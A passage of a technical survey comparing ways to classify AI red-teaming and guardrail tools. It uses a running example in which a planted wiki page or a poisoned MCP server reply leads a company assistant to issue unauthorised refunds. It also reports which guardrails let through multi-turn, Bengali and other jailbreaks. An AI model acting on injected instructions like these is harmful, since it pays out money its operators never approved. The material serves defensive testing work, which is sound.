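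If training data had only one row, the provider would tick it and overlook the lack of a tool that checks rankings. A separate row for alignment would stay empty until the provider found such a tool. The provider would also repair the two kinds of data differently, by removing bad pairs in one case and by discarding an evaluator's rankings and rebuilding the reward model in the other. Batzolis and colleagues make the same point about attacks on reward models, but as an illustration, not as a test of their scheme.

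Splitting the stage also has drawbacks. A log that records who added each item would help in both stages, so it would need two entries. The company with the assistant has no access to either dataset, so neither row is useful to it. It benefits more from a different boundary in the same model. Batzolis and colleagues put the store of retrieved documents in the Application layer, separate from training data. Dror puts both under one data stage, though a wiki page and a training example have different editors and need different repairs.

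The model has 32 stages, 12 operational sub-stages and nine governance categories, or 53 units in total. The researchers acknowledge the burden and suggest adopting the model gradually. An organisation can start with the four layers and three handovers, then add 13 stages that the researchers consider neglected elsewhere, and use the whole scheme only when its security work has matured. For most deployers, the four layers will probably be enough, with a few finer divisions in the Application layer.

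### Sorting by attack step or by layer

An attack on the company assistant might begin with the ATLAS tactic of reconnaissance, when the attacker learns that the company lets an assistant handle refunds. The attacker then writes a false page (AI attack staging), gets it into the wiki (initial access) and has the assistant copy the page's instruction into its memory file (persistence). The refunds count as impact, a tactic that includes manipulating business processes.

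This arrangement helps testers plan an exercise, because they can see how many chances the defenders have to interrupt the attack. It is less useful for organising purchases. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of the staging offline, where it is hard to mitigate, so some steps will have few defence tools however good the market is. The refund limit works at the last step whatever route the attacker took, but the company can't tell from that placement when to build it or who should maintain it.

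OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) sorts tests by the part of the system under examination. It uses four headings:

- **Model.** Testers examine the model by itself for bias, harmful output and weak resistance to attack.
- **Implementation.** They try to get past guardrails and poison the documents that the assistant retrieves.
- **System.** They attack the surrounding software, such as the link to the refund system, and examine its supply chain.
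- **Runtime.** They look at how people, agents and business processes interact, including whether staff trust the assistant too much.

Sorting tools by layer gives buyers information that sorting by stage leaves out. Two products may both fall under Test & Evaluate, though one sends prompts to the model alone and the other tests the whole assistant through its documents and tools. The guide warns that common testing tools usually specialise in standalone models or web interfaces, and that many of those used on the model may not work directly in the other three areas. A company that chose by stage alone could buy a model scanner that might not work on the rest of its assistant.

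The layers overlap somewhat. OWASP's checklists put tests for evading a model firewall under both implementation and system. "Runtime" is also an odd name for a layer, since it refers to a time but the guide uses it for people and processes.

OWASP itself keeps layers and stages apart. The guide has a separate lifecycle view with three phases (acquisition, experimentation and training, and serving), whose goals determine which tests a team runs and when. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming*, a summary of the guide, reports that OWASP recommends considering the lifecycle phase, the scope of the risk and its source together. A planted document shows why one label is not enough:

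| Way of sorting | What it tells the company | Place of the planted document |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | When to act and, roughly, who should do it | Data stage, or whenever someone edits the wiki |
| Attack step | How far the attacker has got | Several steps, from staging to impact |
| Layer under test | Which part a tool must be able to reach | Implementation |

Sorting tools by both stage and layer seems most useful for a company buying them. Sorting by attack step is better for planning an exercise with tools the company already has.

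### Tools that belong in several stages

A scanner can run both before release and in production. Before release, it attacks a copy of the assistant that has fake customer records and no access to money. In production, it must not trigger real refunds or fill the memory file with hostile notes, and someone must be on duty to handle what it finds. The company needs both capabilities and should test each one, even if the software is the same. Listing the scanner under both stages is accurate only if it can do both jobs.

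Red teaming does not belong under a single stage. Batzolis and colleagues give it a separate stage in the Model layer, before distribution, so a company that followed their scheme literally would have no red-team stage for its finished assistant. MITRE instead tags its "AI Red Team" mitigation with all six phases.

A company tests a guardrail before release but uses it afterwards, to block a suspicious refund or redact a customer's address. MITRE tags guardrails with the model engineering, model evaluation, deployment, and monitoring phases. Those tags do not distinguish a product that blocks attacks from one that tests whether another product blocks them. It would be clearer to list two capabilities: "block an unsafe refund before payment" for the blue team under Deploy, and "measure how often unsafe refunds get past the block" for the red team under Test & Evaluate. A guardrail seller could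 then claim the second capability only by supplying the test.

The hardest case, which Modalavalasa raised, is an agent that changes without a new release. Suppose the assistant uses an outside MCP server to convert currencies, and the server's owner adds a line to its replies telling the assistant to approve any refund under 50 euros. In July 2026, MITRE added poisoned agent tools to ATLAS as a separate sub-technique, whose description includes replies designed to manipulate an agent.

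Two of the stages in Batzolis and colleagues' taxonomy partly fit this case. Updates covers changes that arrive automatically, often without review, through channels the company already trusts. Agency and Permission Control covers what an agent may do through protocols such as MCP. The server's owner made an update, but the company encountered it as a permissions problem. Listing a defence under both stages would help a buyer find it, but the company would still not know when to rerun its tests, because no release had occurred to prompt them.

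The company needs a trigger for repeating its tests. MITRE advises repeating red-team exercises whenever the system, its components, its intended use or its environment changes. The company could store a copy of each outside tool's description and rerun its attacks when the description changes. That would miss a server whose replies change while its description stays the same, so the company would also need scheduled tests and a check on every refund. A tool taxonomy could record both a tool's stage and what triggers its use, whether a release, a schedule or a change to a component.

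### What multiple placement costs

Listing a tool under several stages solves the scanner's problem and part of the guardrail's, whereas listing it under only one loses information. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) used a language model to assign each software package to one lifecycle phase, and acknowledged that this was a simplification because some packages span several. Anyone searching for those packages under one of their other phases would miss them.

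Stage labels become less useful for sorting when each tool has more of them. The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 37 mitigations with 93 phase tags, an average of 2.5 each. Only ten mitigations have a single tag. Twenty-six have the Deployment tag, so a company that filtered the list for Deployment would remove fewer than a third of the entries. OWASP's product directory has a similar problem, with about two claimed stages per entry, and sellers have an incentive to claim more.

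Some of the single tags are also doubtful. The mitigations tagged only with Deployment include three on permissions for agents and their tools, human approval of an agent's actions, and limits on tool use after an agent reads untrusted data. The company would do better to decide during planning what its assistant may do with refunds, since a developer who assumes unlimited access may build software that is awkward to restrict later.

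A taxonomy can list a tool under more than one stage and still be useful if it requires a reason for each listing. For example, the scanner might appear under Test & Evaluate because it attacks a copy of the whole assistant, and under Operate because it repeats stored attacks every night with payments switched off. Each reason includes a target and a task that a buyer can try out. Writing and checking these reasons would be a lot of work for a directory as large as OWASP's.

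## Sorting attack tools by how they are built

Two tools can belong to the same lifecycle stage and work quite differently. Under Test & Evaluate, a company could run both garak and *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for evaluating language models. It could choose from ready-made attacks in garak but might have to write much of the test itself before using Inspect. A classification by design records what the tester must supply, where the attacks come from, what determines whether they worked and what the tester gets at the end.

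Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) took this approach in a survey of 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation. Eighteen can run tests directly against a target. The other five only assist testers, for example by generating prompts. Yee (2025) maintains the survey's public catalogue, and its 25 August 2025 version has 24 entries, including six assistive tools.

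### The threat model inside a tool

A threat model describes the system under test, its weaknesses and the circumstances in which they could cause harm, including who is using the system and why. CSET argues that every tool has a threat model built in, because its design determines which systems it can reach, what it can send them and whom it can imitate. For example, a bank that fears burglars might give its testers lockpicks, but to test whether a con artist could talk an employee into opening the vault, they would need something else, such as personnel files.

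A tool that sends hostile messages through the company assistant's chat simulates a user who types attacks, not an honest employee whose vague request leads the assistant to refund the wrong order. If the tool finds nothing, the company has learned something about the risk of typed attacks but very little about the risk of such mistakes.

A tool's threat model can be hard to identify, however. CSET says that garak's centres on prompt injection, but CSET's own catalogue gives the tool's risk scope as unintended or unsafe generation. Garak's package page also lists hallucination and misinformation, which can occur without an attacker. A buyer would learn more from a tool's list of tests than from a one-line description.

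### Scanners and harnesses

CSET compared the tools on their structure, their use of generative AI, their interface and their output. The structures range between two extremes:

- **A scanner** sends ready-made attacks to a target and reports which succeeded. CSET calls this a benchmark-style tool and gives garak as the typical example.
- **An evaluation harness** provides the machinery for running tests, and the testers supply the data and often some code. CSET's typical example is Inspect.

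A scanner is convenient and can run many tests at once. But its fixed set of prompts cannot adapt to the target's output, and it goes out of date unless a developer keeps adding attacks. CSET found that many existing tools have no active developer. A harness is more flexible, but a team without programmers may be limited to the tests that come with it.

Suppose the company wants to know whether a planted wiki page can trigger a refund. A scanner could not answer this by sending its stock of injections through the chat and examining the replies. With a harness, the testers could write 20 hostile pages, load each into a copy of the document store, ask a question that retrieves it and check the refund records. This would answer the question but take a few days of programming.

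Yee's catalogue calls harnesses "frameworks" and scanners "tools" or "toolkits". By that rule, six of the 18 evaluation tools are harnesses and 12 are scanners, though some of the 12 fit badly. HouYi and AnyCoder, for example, don't send a ready-made set of attacks. HouYi generates prompt injections but requires the user to define a task and supply code and data, and AnyCoder is a web page where a person types prompts to coding models. CSET presents harnesses and scanners as ends of a spectrum, and the catalogue's other columns describe these tools better than the label does.

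### Four tools, step by step

The table summarises the catalogue's entries for four tools as they stood in August 2025.

| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Toolkit | Framework | Framework | Framework |
| What the tester supplies | A choice of ready-made tests | Data and code | A choice of tests, data or code | Data and code |
| What generates the attacks | About 30 probes, nearly all fixed | Prompt datasets, about 55 converters and an attacking model | More than 50 plugins and an attacking model | The tester's own dataset |
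| Who can conduct a multi-turn attack | Nobody | An attacking model | A person | A model or a person |
| What judges the result | About 30 detectors, some using AI | AI scorers | AI scorers | AI scorers |
| What comes out | Results on screen and several logs | Results on screen | A table of conversations and a visual report | Results on screen and readable logs |

To use garak, a tester names the target and selects probes, each of which looks for one kind of weakness. Each probe sends its prompts, and a detector checks the replies for signs of failure. According to Help Net Security's *Garak* (2025), garak can connect to most systems that accept requests through REST, a common way for programs to communicate over the web. The company could therefore test the finished assistant as well as the model. The logs record the prompts and replies, and one log lists only the hits.

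NVIDIA and outside contributors both update *garak*, according to the tool's website. AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, dates version 0.14.0 to February 2026 and reports that version 0.14.1 added bootstrap confidence intervals for attack success rates. The bootstrap method draws many random samples from the recorded results and measures how much the rate varies between them. If 15% of 200 attacks succeed, the 95% interval is roughly 10% to 20%. Resampling alone cannot reveal that a detector made the same mistake in every run.

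PyRIT has more components. The tester chooses a target, an attack strategy, a scorer and perhaps some converters, which rewrite prompts, for example by translating or encoding them. In a multi-turn attack on the company assistant, the tester gives a second model the goal of obtaining an undeserved refund, and that model writes the opening message. The scorer checks whether the assistant's reply shows that the attack worked. If it didn't, the attacking model uses the reply to write its next message. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) notes that older models often make better attackers, because their weaker safety training makes them more likely to write harmful text.

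Microsoft's *PyRIT* is both a scanner and a harness. Its package page, now at version 1.2.1, lists a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python framework. Version 1.0.0 also included techniques taken from garak. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* dates that version to 24 July 2026 and version 1.1.0 to 4 September. A taxonomy could still place PyRIT accurately by giving each mode a separate entry. Users of the scanner need to be able to type a command, while users of the framework need to be able to program.

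A Promptfoo user starts with a configuration file that describes the target and selects the tests. Plugins supply tests for particular weaknesses, and a model can write attacks tailored to the application. For the company assistant, a useful attack would mention orders and refunds instead of asking for something generically harmful. Another model scores the replies, and Promptfoo shows the success rates by risk category.

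Promptfoo's owner has changed since CSET's survey. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Acquires Cybersecurity Startup Promptfoo to Strengthen AI Agent Security* (2026). OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for building and operating AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep the tool open source and keep supporting models from many providers. Promptfoo's code repository now describes the company as part of OpenAI and the software as available under the MIT license, which permits almost any use. Socket's *promptfoo* page lists version 0.121.9 and 407 published versions.

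Inspect divides a test into a dataset of test cases, solvers that take the model from a test case to an answer, and scorers that judge the answer. Solvers may include steps such as calling tools or holding a conversation. For the planted page, the company would write a dataset of pages and questions, a solver that runs the assistant on each one, and a scorer that checks for an unauthorised refund.

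The UK AI Security Institute made Inspect open source in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own evaluations of advanced models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. The institute's package listing, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), dates that version to 26 September 2026 and still marks the software as beta. The institute now provides more than 200 ready-made evaluations, although CSET says teams must bring their own datasets. A team that runs one of these evaluations unchanged is using the harness much as it would use a scanner.

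### People and models as judges

CSET found AI scorers in over half of the evaluation tools. Yee's catalogue lists them in ten of 18. Yee classifies ten of the 18 as red-teaming tools, and seven of those have an AI scorer. The other eight are for general evaluation, including several that help researchers interpret models.

In an example from OWASP AI Exchange, the attacker asks for John's phone number and the detector looks for any series of digits. That detector would also count an order number as a leak, and it would miss a phone number written out in words. A language model can usually tell these cases apart, and much faster than a person could, but it may also give a made-up reason for its verdict or repeat the target's mistake. CSET found no discussion of the scores' reliability in any of the tools' documentation.

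None of the tools had built-in support for human scoring. Testers could read the replies in the log, but the tools had no step for sending doubtful replies to a person, recording the verdicts and including them in the success rate. If a company wanted a manager to check 50 of 200 results, someone would have to copy them into a spreadsheet and recalculate the rate by hand.

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) cites two earlier studies whose findings suggest combining human and AI evaluation. It also reports 92% accuracy for the evaluating model in its own testing framework, which shows that developers can publish such a figure. PyRIT now supports human-led testing and lets users review results in a browser, which makes it easier for people to take part. However, their reviews are useful for scoring only if the tool records their verdicts.

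A few lines of code can check whether an attack caused an action, such as a refund, by looking in the refund records, so no person or model has to judge the result. A person or model is more useful for deciding whether a reply revealed confidential information indirectly.

### Interfaces and results

A tool's interface affects which attacks a company tries, because it determines which employees can take part. A customer service manager who can't program could use a graphical interface to test the assistant with the tricks she knows people use to get refunds. CSET considers such interfaces suitable for small evaluations by non-technical testers, but inconvenient for large amounts of data. Command-line tools run large tests quickly, but their text display becomes hard to read after a few dozen queries. A Python library gives testers the most control but requires them to write code.

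Tools also differ in what they report. A query log contains every prompt and reply, while a summary gives figures such as the attack success rate. Suppose two tests of the assistant both show a success rate of 15%. In one, all 30 successes came from text hidden in emails, which the company might stop with a single fix, while in the other they came from 30 unrelated tricks. The company would need the log to see the difference. CSET considers summaries especially risky when an AI scorer produced the figures, because users cannot check the figures without the replies.

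### Static and dynamic tools

Kaplan, Warnecke and Archibald (2025), in *BLACKICE*, use a simpler division. They work on the AI red team at Databricks, a data and AI company, and packaged 14 open-source tools in a container, which includes everything the tools need to run. Their model was Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with a large collection of security-testing tools. BlackIce divides its contents into two groups:

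- **Static tools** run from a command line and require little programming. They include garak, Promptfoo and Giskard, which tests language models and document-retrieval systems.
- **Dynamic tools** offer similar tests but also let users write custom attacks in Python. They include PyRIT.

The main purpose of this division is to get the software installed. Each static tool has its own isolated environment, while the dynamic tools share one so that users can combine them. Kaplan and colleagues report some exceptions. Giskard had no command-line interface, so they wrote one to classify it as static. CleverHans, EasyEdit and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) met the definition of dynamic tools, but BlackIce installs them as static tools because they needed older supporting software that conflicted with current tools.

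These labels describe how to start a tool inside BlackIce, so a buyer should not use them to judge how far the tool can be customised elsewhere. Yee lists Python interfaces for garak and Promptfoo as well, and describes good documentation for writing custom attacks in FuzzyAI, which BlackIce also calls static.

Kaplan and colleagues also map BlackIce to two lists of threats, MITRE ATLAS and the Databricks AI Security Framework. The mapping lists six capabilities and nine ATLAS techniques. For example, it matches tests of indirect prompt injection, through a retrieved document or an email, with the ATLAS technique for prompt injection and a Databricks entry on controlling input sources. A company that records its risks by ATLAS technique can use the mapping to see which ones BlackIce can test. But the mapping describes the collection as a whole, so the company would still have to find out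 which of the 14 tools to use to test for prompt injection through emails.

### Predictive and generative targets

OWASP AI Exchange first sorts attack tools by whether they attack generative AI or predictive AI, which classifies things or makes predictions. The review covers five open-source tools for each:

| Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|
| ART | PyRIT |
| Armory | garak |
| Foolbox | Prompt Fuzzer |
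| DeepSec | Guardrails AI |
| TextAttack | Promptfoo |

The two kinds of target often need different attacks. A tester may use an image classifier's internal parameters to calculate small changes to a picture that make the model misclassify it. An attack on the company assistant usually consists of words. If the company also had a model that scored refund requests for fraud, it would need a tool from the left-hand column to test that model and one from the right-hand column to test the assistant.

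The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. The review treats direct prompt injection as a threat to generative AI, but also says that Armory, a predictive tool, tests for it. Yee's catalogue lists language models among ART's targets.

OWASP AI Exchange rates each tool as high, medium or low on popularity, community support, scalability and integration. A tool needs more than 3,000 GitHub stars to rate high for popularity, and one with fewer than 1,000 rates low. To rate high for community support, a tool needs more than 100 contributors and replies to reported problems in under three days.

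Some tools meet only half of a criterion. PyRIT had more than 125 contributors (high) but dealt with problems within a week (medium). Garak had about 27 contributors (low) and a similar response time. The published thresholds include no rule for which half decides the rating. More importantly, none of the four ratings measures whether a tool finds weaknesses. They would help a company judge whether it could get support for a tool, but not whether the tool would find the planted page.

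The review is also old, with a stated cutoff of September 2024, although some of its counts date from December. At that time, PyRIT had about 2,000 stars, which would have rated medium for popularity. Rubinlake now lists about 4,500, which would rate high. The review also recorded a proprietary licence for Promptfoo's red-teaming code, while the repository now lists the project as MIT licensed.

### Tools that fit badly

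NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails checks prompts and responses and can replace an unsafe answer with a safe one. It is a defence, but Yee's catalogue lists it as "assistive", alongside tools that help people write attacks, such as Parseltongue, which converts text into other encodings, and The Big Prompt Library, which collects jailbreaks and system prompts. NeMo Guardrails seems to be in this group because it does not run evaluations, a broad criterion that many unrelated tools would also meet.

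A red team might still use NeMo Guardrails by placing it in front of a copy of the assistant and seeing which attacks got through. It would then be part of the target, and garak or PyRIT would run the attacks. A catalogue that includes defences for this purpose should give them their own category. Otherwise, a buyer who filters the list for assistive tools might expect NeMo Guardrails to help write prompts.

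OWASP AI Exchange has the same problem with Guardrails AI, a defensive product that it lists as a red-team tool. One row of the entry records that Guardrails AI provides prevention, which PyRIT and garak do not. But all three have ticks for the same threats, evasion and direct prompt injection, and a tick, like "prompt injection" on a seller's data sheet, doesn't show whether a tool is a scanner or a filter.

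Garak itself fits the categories well enough, but each scheme describes it differently:

| Source | Description of garak | What the description is about |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Benchmark-style | Who supplies the tests |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Static | How the user runs it |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Generative AI tool | What it attacks |
| Lempinen and colleagues | Heavily reliant on static datasets | Where the prompts come from |
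| garak's package page | Static, dynamic and adaptive probes | How each prompt is produced |

Most of these descriptions are compatible. Kaplan and colleagues call garak static because it runs from a command line, while the package page uses "static" to describe probes with fixed prompts, so a tool could be static in one sense and adaptive in the other.

CSET and garak's developers disagree over how much the tool adapts its attacks. In *Garak*, a conference session on the tool, Derczynski and Galinkin described probes that use fixed prompts, probes that assemble prompts during the test, and probes that base their next step on the model's behaviour. Yee found that most of the probes were fixed and only one was adaptive. Her count supports CSET's view of the typical test, as well as the developers' claim that garak can do more. The proportion may have changed since August 2025, so a buyer who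 needs adaptive attacks should check the current list of probes.

### Attack tools that take instructions

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) favours a newer design that fits neither end of CSET's spectrum. The operator gives an agent an objective in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the attacks and puts together the test. For the company, the objective might be to obtain a refund for an order that nobody returned. The paper argues that existing tools leave too much work to the operator. PyRIT's users have to know which attacks suit a target and how to combine converters, garak's users configure and run it from a command line, and Promptfoo's users write configuration files.

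Such an agent could be as flexible as a harness without requiring programming. However, the operator would have less control over the method, and the agent might choose different attacks each time. If the first attack succeeded and the second failed, the company could not tell whether its repair had worked or the agent had tried something else. To find out, it would need to save the successful attack and replay it exactly. A taxonomy should therefore record whether an agent can save and replay attacks, as well as how it takes instructions.

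### How mature the tools are

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming tools lag behind those for ordinary computer security. Security testers have Kali Linux and Metasploit, which bring together many well-maintained tools that testers can combine. Open-source AI tools are largely research code, and are often neither regularly maintained nor designed for large tests. They also concentrate on the model and ignore much of the software around it. Companies are developing commercial alternatives, but Sinha and colleagues say it is unclear how many people use them.

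The complaint about maintenance no longer applies to the best-known tools. Microsoft released several versions of PyRIT in 2026, and Inspect had a release in late September. Webster and D'Angelo say more than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo and 130,000 are active each month. Those are the company's own figures, but even a fraction of them would be large for research code. Garak, Promptfoo and Inspect still have version numbers below 1.0, which often means developers expect to change how the software works.

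These four are a favourable sample, though, because NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and the British government back them. OWASP AI Exchange found that the developers of Prompt Fuzzer stopped updating it in summer 2024. The outdated requirements of CleverHans, EasyEdit and ART also caused problems for BlackIce. A company should therefore check how well each tool it considers is maintained, rather than rely on the field's reputation.

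BlackIce partly meets the demand for something like Kali Linux by giving testers one environment with fixed versions of 14 tools, so a team can repeat an old test without an update changing the result. But it covers only AI, and Sinha and colleagues also want AI tools to work with ordinary security software. This matters because, as OWASP AI Exchange explains, an MCP server can have familiar flaws, such as one that lets an attacker send commands to a database, and a tester who examines only the prompts will not find them.

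Tools have also begun to test complete applications rather than only the model. PyRIT can now do this by sending web requests or controlling a browser. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), an industry report published in June, uses hands-on tests and a gap analysis to assess how well PyRIT handles threats to agents. Outside evaluation like this is a sign that a tool has moved beyond research.

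Some of the later criticism repeats earlier work. The February 2026 systematic review calls generative AI red teaming fragmented and lacking in standard methods, but it takes this from an earlier comparison of the AI and cybersecurity literature. Lempinen and colleagues say that garak has a high margin of error and that PyRIT lacks formal reporting, but they adapted their table from earlier studies and are also presenting their own framework. Neither publication shows how the 2026 versions of garak and PyRIT perform.

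Sinha and colleagues recommend that developers build logging, reproducibility and safety controls into their tools. Yee's catalogue has a column for logs but none for safety controls. A company testing an assistant that can issue refunds would have to find out separately how each tool prevents a successful attack from paying out real money.

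## Sorting defence tools by where and how they act

A tester can run garak overnight, but a guardrail has to check each message to the company assistant while an employee waits for the answer. The guardrail's position determines what it can inspect and how much delay it adds, so researchers usually sort guardrails by position and by how they reach a decision.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematisation of earlier research, classifies 45 guardrails against jailbreaks along six dimensions. The guardrails can differ widely in design.

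SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes some characters in each. It sends the copies to the model, searches the replies for key phrases, such as those used in refusals, and takes a vote. Some jailbreaks depend on a computed string of odd characters, which may stop working when a few characters change.

GradSafe uses the model's internals to detect unsafe prompts. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates a gradient, which measures how changes to the model's weights would affect the chance of that reply. GradSafe flags the prompt if the gradient for certain safety-critical weights resembles the gradients of known unsafe prompts.

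Llama Guard is a separate language model, fine-tuned to recognise harmful text and name the category of harm. It can read the prompt alone or the prompt together with the reply.

| Dimension | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention stage: before, during or after the model runs | After | During | Before or after |
| Technical paradigm: rules, a classifier or statistical test, or a language model | Rules | Statistical test | Language model |
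| Granularity: single tokens (words or parts of words), a whole text, or a session | Token | Whole text | Whole text, or session when it also reads the reply |
| Reactiveness: static if it leaves the input alone, dynamic if it alters it | Dynamic | Static | Static |
| Applicability: whether it works without access to the model's internals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explainability: what a user can learn about the decision | Matched phrases and votes | A similarity score | A category of harm |

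Some of these placements are debatable. Wang and colleagues put SmoothLLM after the model because it evaluates replies, but it also has to alter the prompt beforehand and run the model several times. They define session-level guardrails as those that consider the whole conversation, but in their experiments they use the term for guardrails that read one prompt and its reply. Their introduction describes reactiveness as the difference between predefined and adaptive defences, while their taxonomy bases it on whether the guardrail alters the input. A filter that learned from new attacks but left every prompt unchanged would be dynamic by the first description and static by the second.

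The company should probably first check which tools it can use. If it rents its model from a provider, it cannot calculate gradients, so it could use GradSafe only if the provider ran it.

### Protection, cost and harm to normal use

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails in 13 configurations, using nine attack methods on two open models. The attacks included 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had used in practice, 315 prompts in Bengali and 600 multi-turn attacks. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply scored 5. The researchers measured harm to normal use with 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that looked toxic.

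The table shows some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The pass rate is the share of attacks that the guardrail let through, whether or not the model then refused. The last three columns rank each configuration from 0 (worst of the 13) to 1 (best), based on the harmless prompts that looked toxic.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | Pass rate | Speed | Memory use | Normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
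| None | 23.7% | – | – | – | – |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 64.0% | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Llama Guard, on prompts | 22.7% | 70.4% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, on replies | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

GradSafe and Llama Guard hardly changed the attack success rate. When Llama Guard checked prompts, it blocked about 30% of the attacks, but the success rate fell by only one percentage point, evidently because Llama 3 would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway.

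Attacks succeeded more often on average with SmoothLLM than without a guardrail, but only because of one multi-turn method, ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 23% to 89%. The other eight methods averaged about 23% with SmoothLLM and 24% without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that SmoothLLM mainly helps against attacks that use computed strings of characters, and it did cut the success rate of one such attack from 13% to 2%. That would explain a small overall benefit, but not the increase for ActorAttack.

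The pass rates for checking prompts and checking replies are not directly comparable. When Llama Guard and two other guardrails checked replies, their pass rates equalled their attack success rates for every method. This suggests that the researchers counted a pass only when the reply was harmful, which would credit the guardrails with the model's own refusals. Measured by attack success rate, Llama Guard protected almost equally well whether it checked prompts or replies.

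Checking replies as well as prompts reduced wrongful blocking. When WildGuard, a language-model guardrail, read only prompts, it wrongly blocked more than 10% of the harmless ones that looked toxic, but this fell below 5% when it also read replies. Checking replies adds delay, because the guardrail has to wait for the model to finish. A guardrail that checks prompts can stop a bad request early, which sometimes saves time. Most configurations added no more than about half a second.

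A guardrail's technical paradigm did not reliably predict its memory use. Language-model guardrails generally used more memory, but GradSafe used more than several of them. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before judging, gave the best protection and used the most memory.

A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading. Perplexity Filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability, scored best on normal use but let through every prompt from eight of the nine attack methods.

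Wang and colleagues combined the two attack measures, delay, memory and false alarms into one score, weighting all five equally. Prompt Guard came first, although it let through every attack in Bengali. GuardReasoner came last when it checked prompts, despite having the lowest attack success rate. The researchers acknowledge that the best choice depends on the setting. A company whose assistant can pay out money would probably weight attack success much more heavily than memory.

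None of the guardrails reliably stopped X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack planned by several AI agents. It succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail, 64% with GradientCuff and at least 85% with every other configuration. Attackers who know which guardrail they face can also tailor their prompts to it, so results from fixed prompts may overstate its protection.

The tests provide little evidence about the company's main worry, a false refund, because the evaluator looked for harmful text and a request to refund an order contains none. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues sent 203 prompt injections to the language-model guardrails. The injections did not make the guardrails abandon their task, but the researchers call the guardrails' ability to filter them modest at best.

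### Firewalls, guardrails and posture management

Few vendors list a product as a "static, token-level guardrail". OWASP's 2025 reference guide uses broader product types: LLM firewalls, guardrails and AI security posture management. Firewalls and guardrails block or edit messages that break a rule, and a guardrail may also examine the model's internal computation. Posture management looks for unsafe settings, such as permission for the assistant's account to issue refunds of any size.

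Posture management is a separate kind of tool. If the company switched it off, every message and refund would go through as before, but the company might not notice the next bad setting. Switching off a firewall or guardrail would immediately let through messages it used to block.

Firewalls and guardrails are much harder to tell apart. A guardrail can check prompts, responses and tool calls, just as NeuralTrust's firewall does, and either can use keywords, a classifier or a language model.

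Position is the best candidate for distinguishing firewalls from guardrails. "Firewall" suggests a separate checkpoint on the network that can protect several applications without changes to their code, while developers often build a guardrail into one application. A network checkpoint cannot inspect anything that stays inside the application, such as the assistant's memory file if it is on the same machine. It also cannot calculate the model's gradients, which GradSafe needs, so GradSafe could not work as a firewall.

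But this distinction describes how a product is installed more than the product itself. The company could call Llama Guard from the assistant's code, or run it at a gateway that handles all the company's AI traffic. The model would make the same judgements either way, yet a seller could call one arrangement a guardrail and the other a firewall. So the two names are mostly sellers' labels. A taxonomy would give buyers more information if it recorded where a product runs, what it can inspect and what it can block.

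### Controls that agents need

Five of Wang and colleagues' six dimensions describe how a guardrail examines text or a model's internal computation, and the sixth describes how it explains the result. The company's refund limit does not fit these dimensions well, because it checks the refund amount regardless of how the request came about.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, agrees with Modalavalasa that checks on inputs and outputs are not enough for an agent. Chu adds that harm can come from a series of permitted actions, and that an attack can remain in memory for weeks before taking effect. The argument about agents is persuasive, but Chu also holds that such filters cover a model that keeps nothing between requests. This overstates their protection even for a simple chatbot, because a filter may see every input and output and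 still miss attacks, as often happened in Wang and colleagues' tests.

Chu divides an agent into seven layers, including memory, tool execution and governance, and claims that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. This claim does not cover attacks that cross layers, as many do. For example, a false note in the assistant's memory does no financial damage until the assistant calls the refund tool, and a limit on that tool can stop the payment without detecting the note.

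The company assistant needs at least four controls that a text filter does not supply:

- **Tool permissions** determine which tools the assistant may use and with what inputs. The company might allow refunds of up to 100 euros on orders that a customer has returned.
- **Identity** determines whose authority the assistant is using. If a temporary worker asks about a customer, the assistant should not use its own wider access to open a record that the worker may not see.
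- **Memory scope** determines who can be affected by a stored note. A note from one employee's conversation should not change the answers that everyone else receives.
- **Logging** records what the assistant did, with what inputs and for whom.

Existing policy engines, such as Open Policy Agent and Cedar, can handle parts of this. They compare a request with written rules and give the same answer each time. But Microsoft points out that these engines have no model of an agent's work. Developers still have to decide when to consult the engine, what information to send it and how to enforce its answer. The company could easily end up with rules scattered across the assistant's instructions, its code and several products.

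### What the Agent Control Standard specifies

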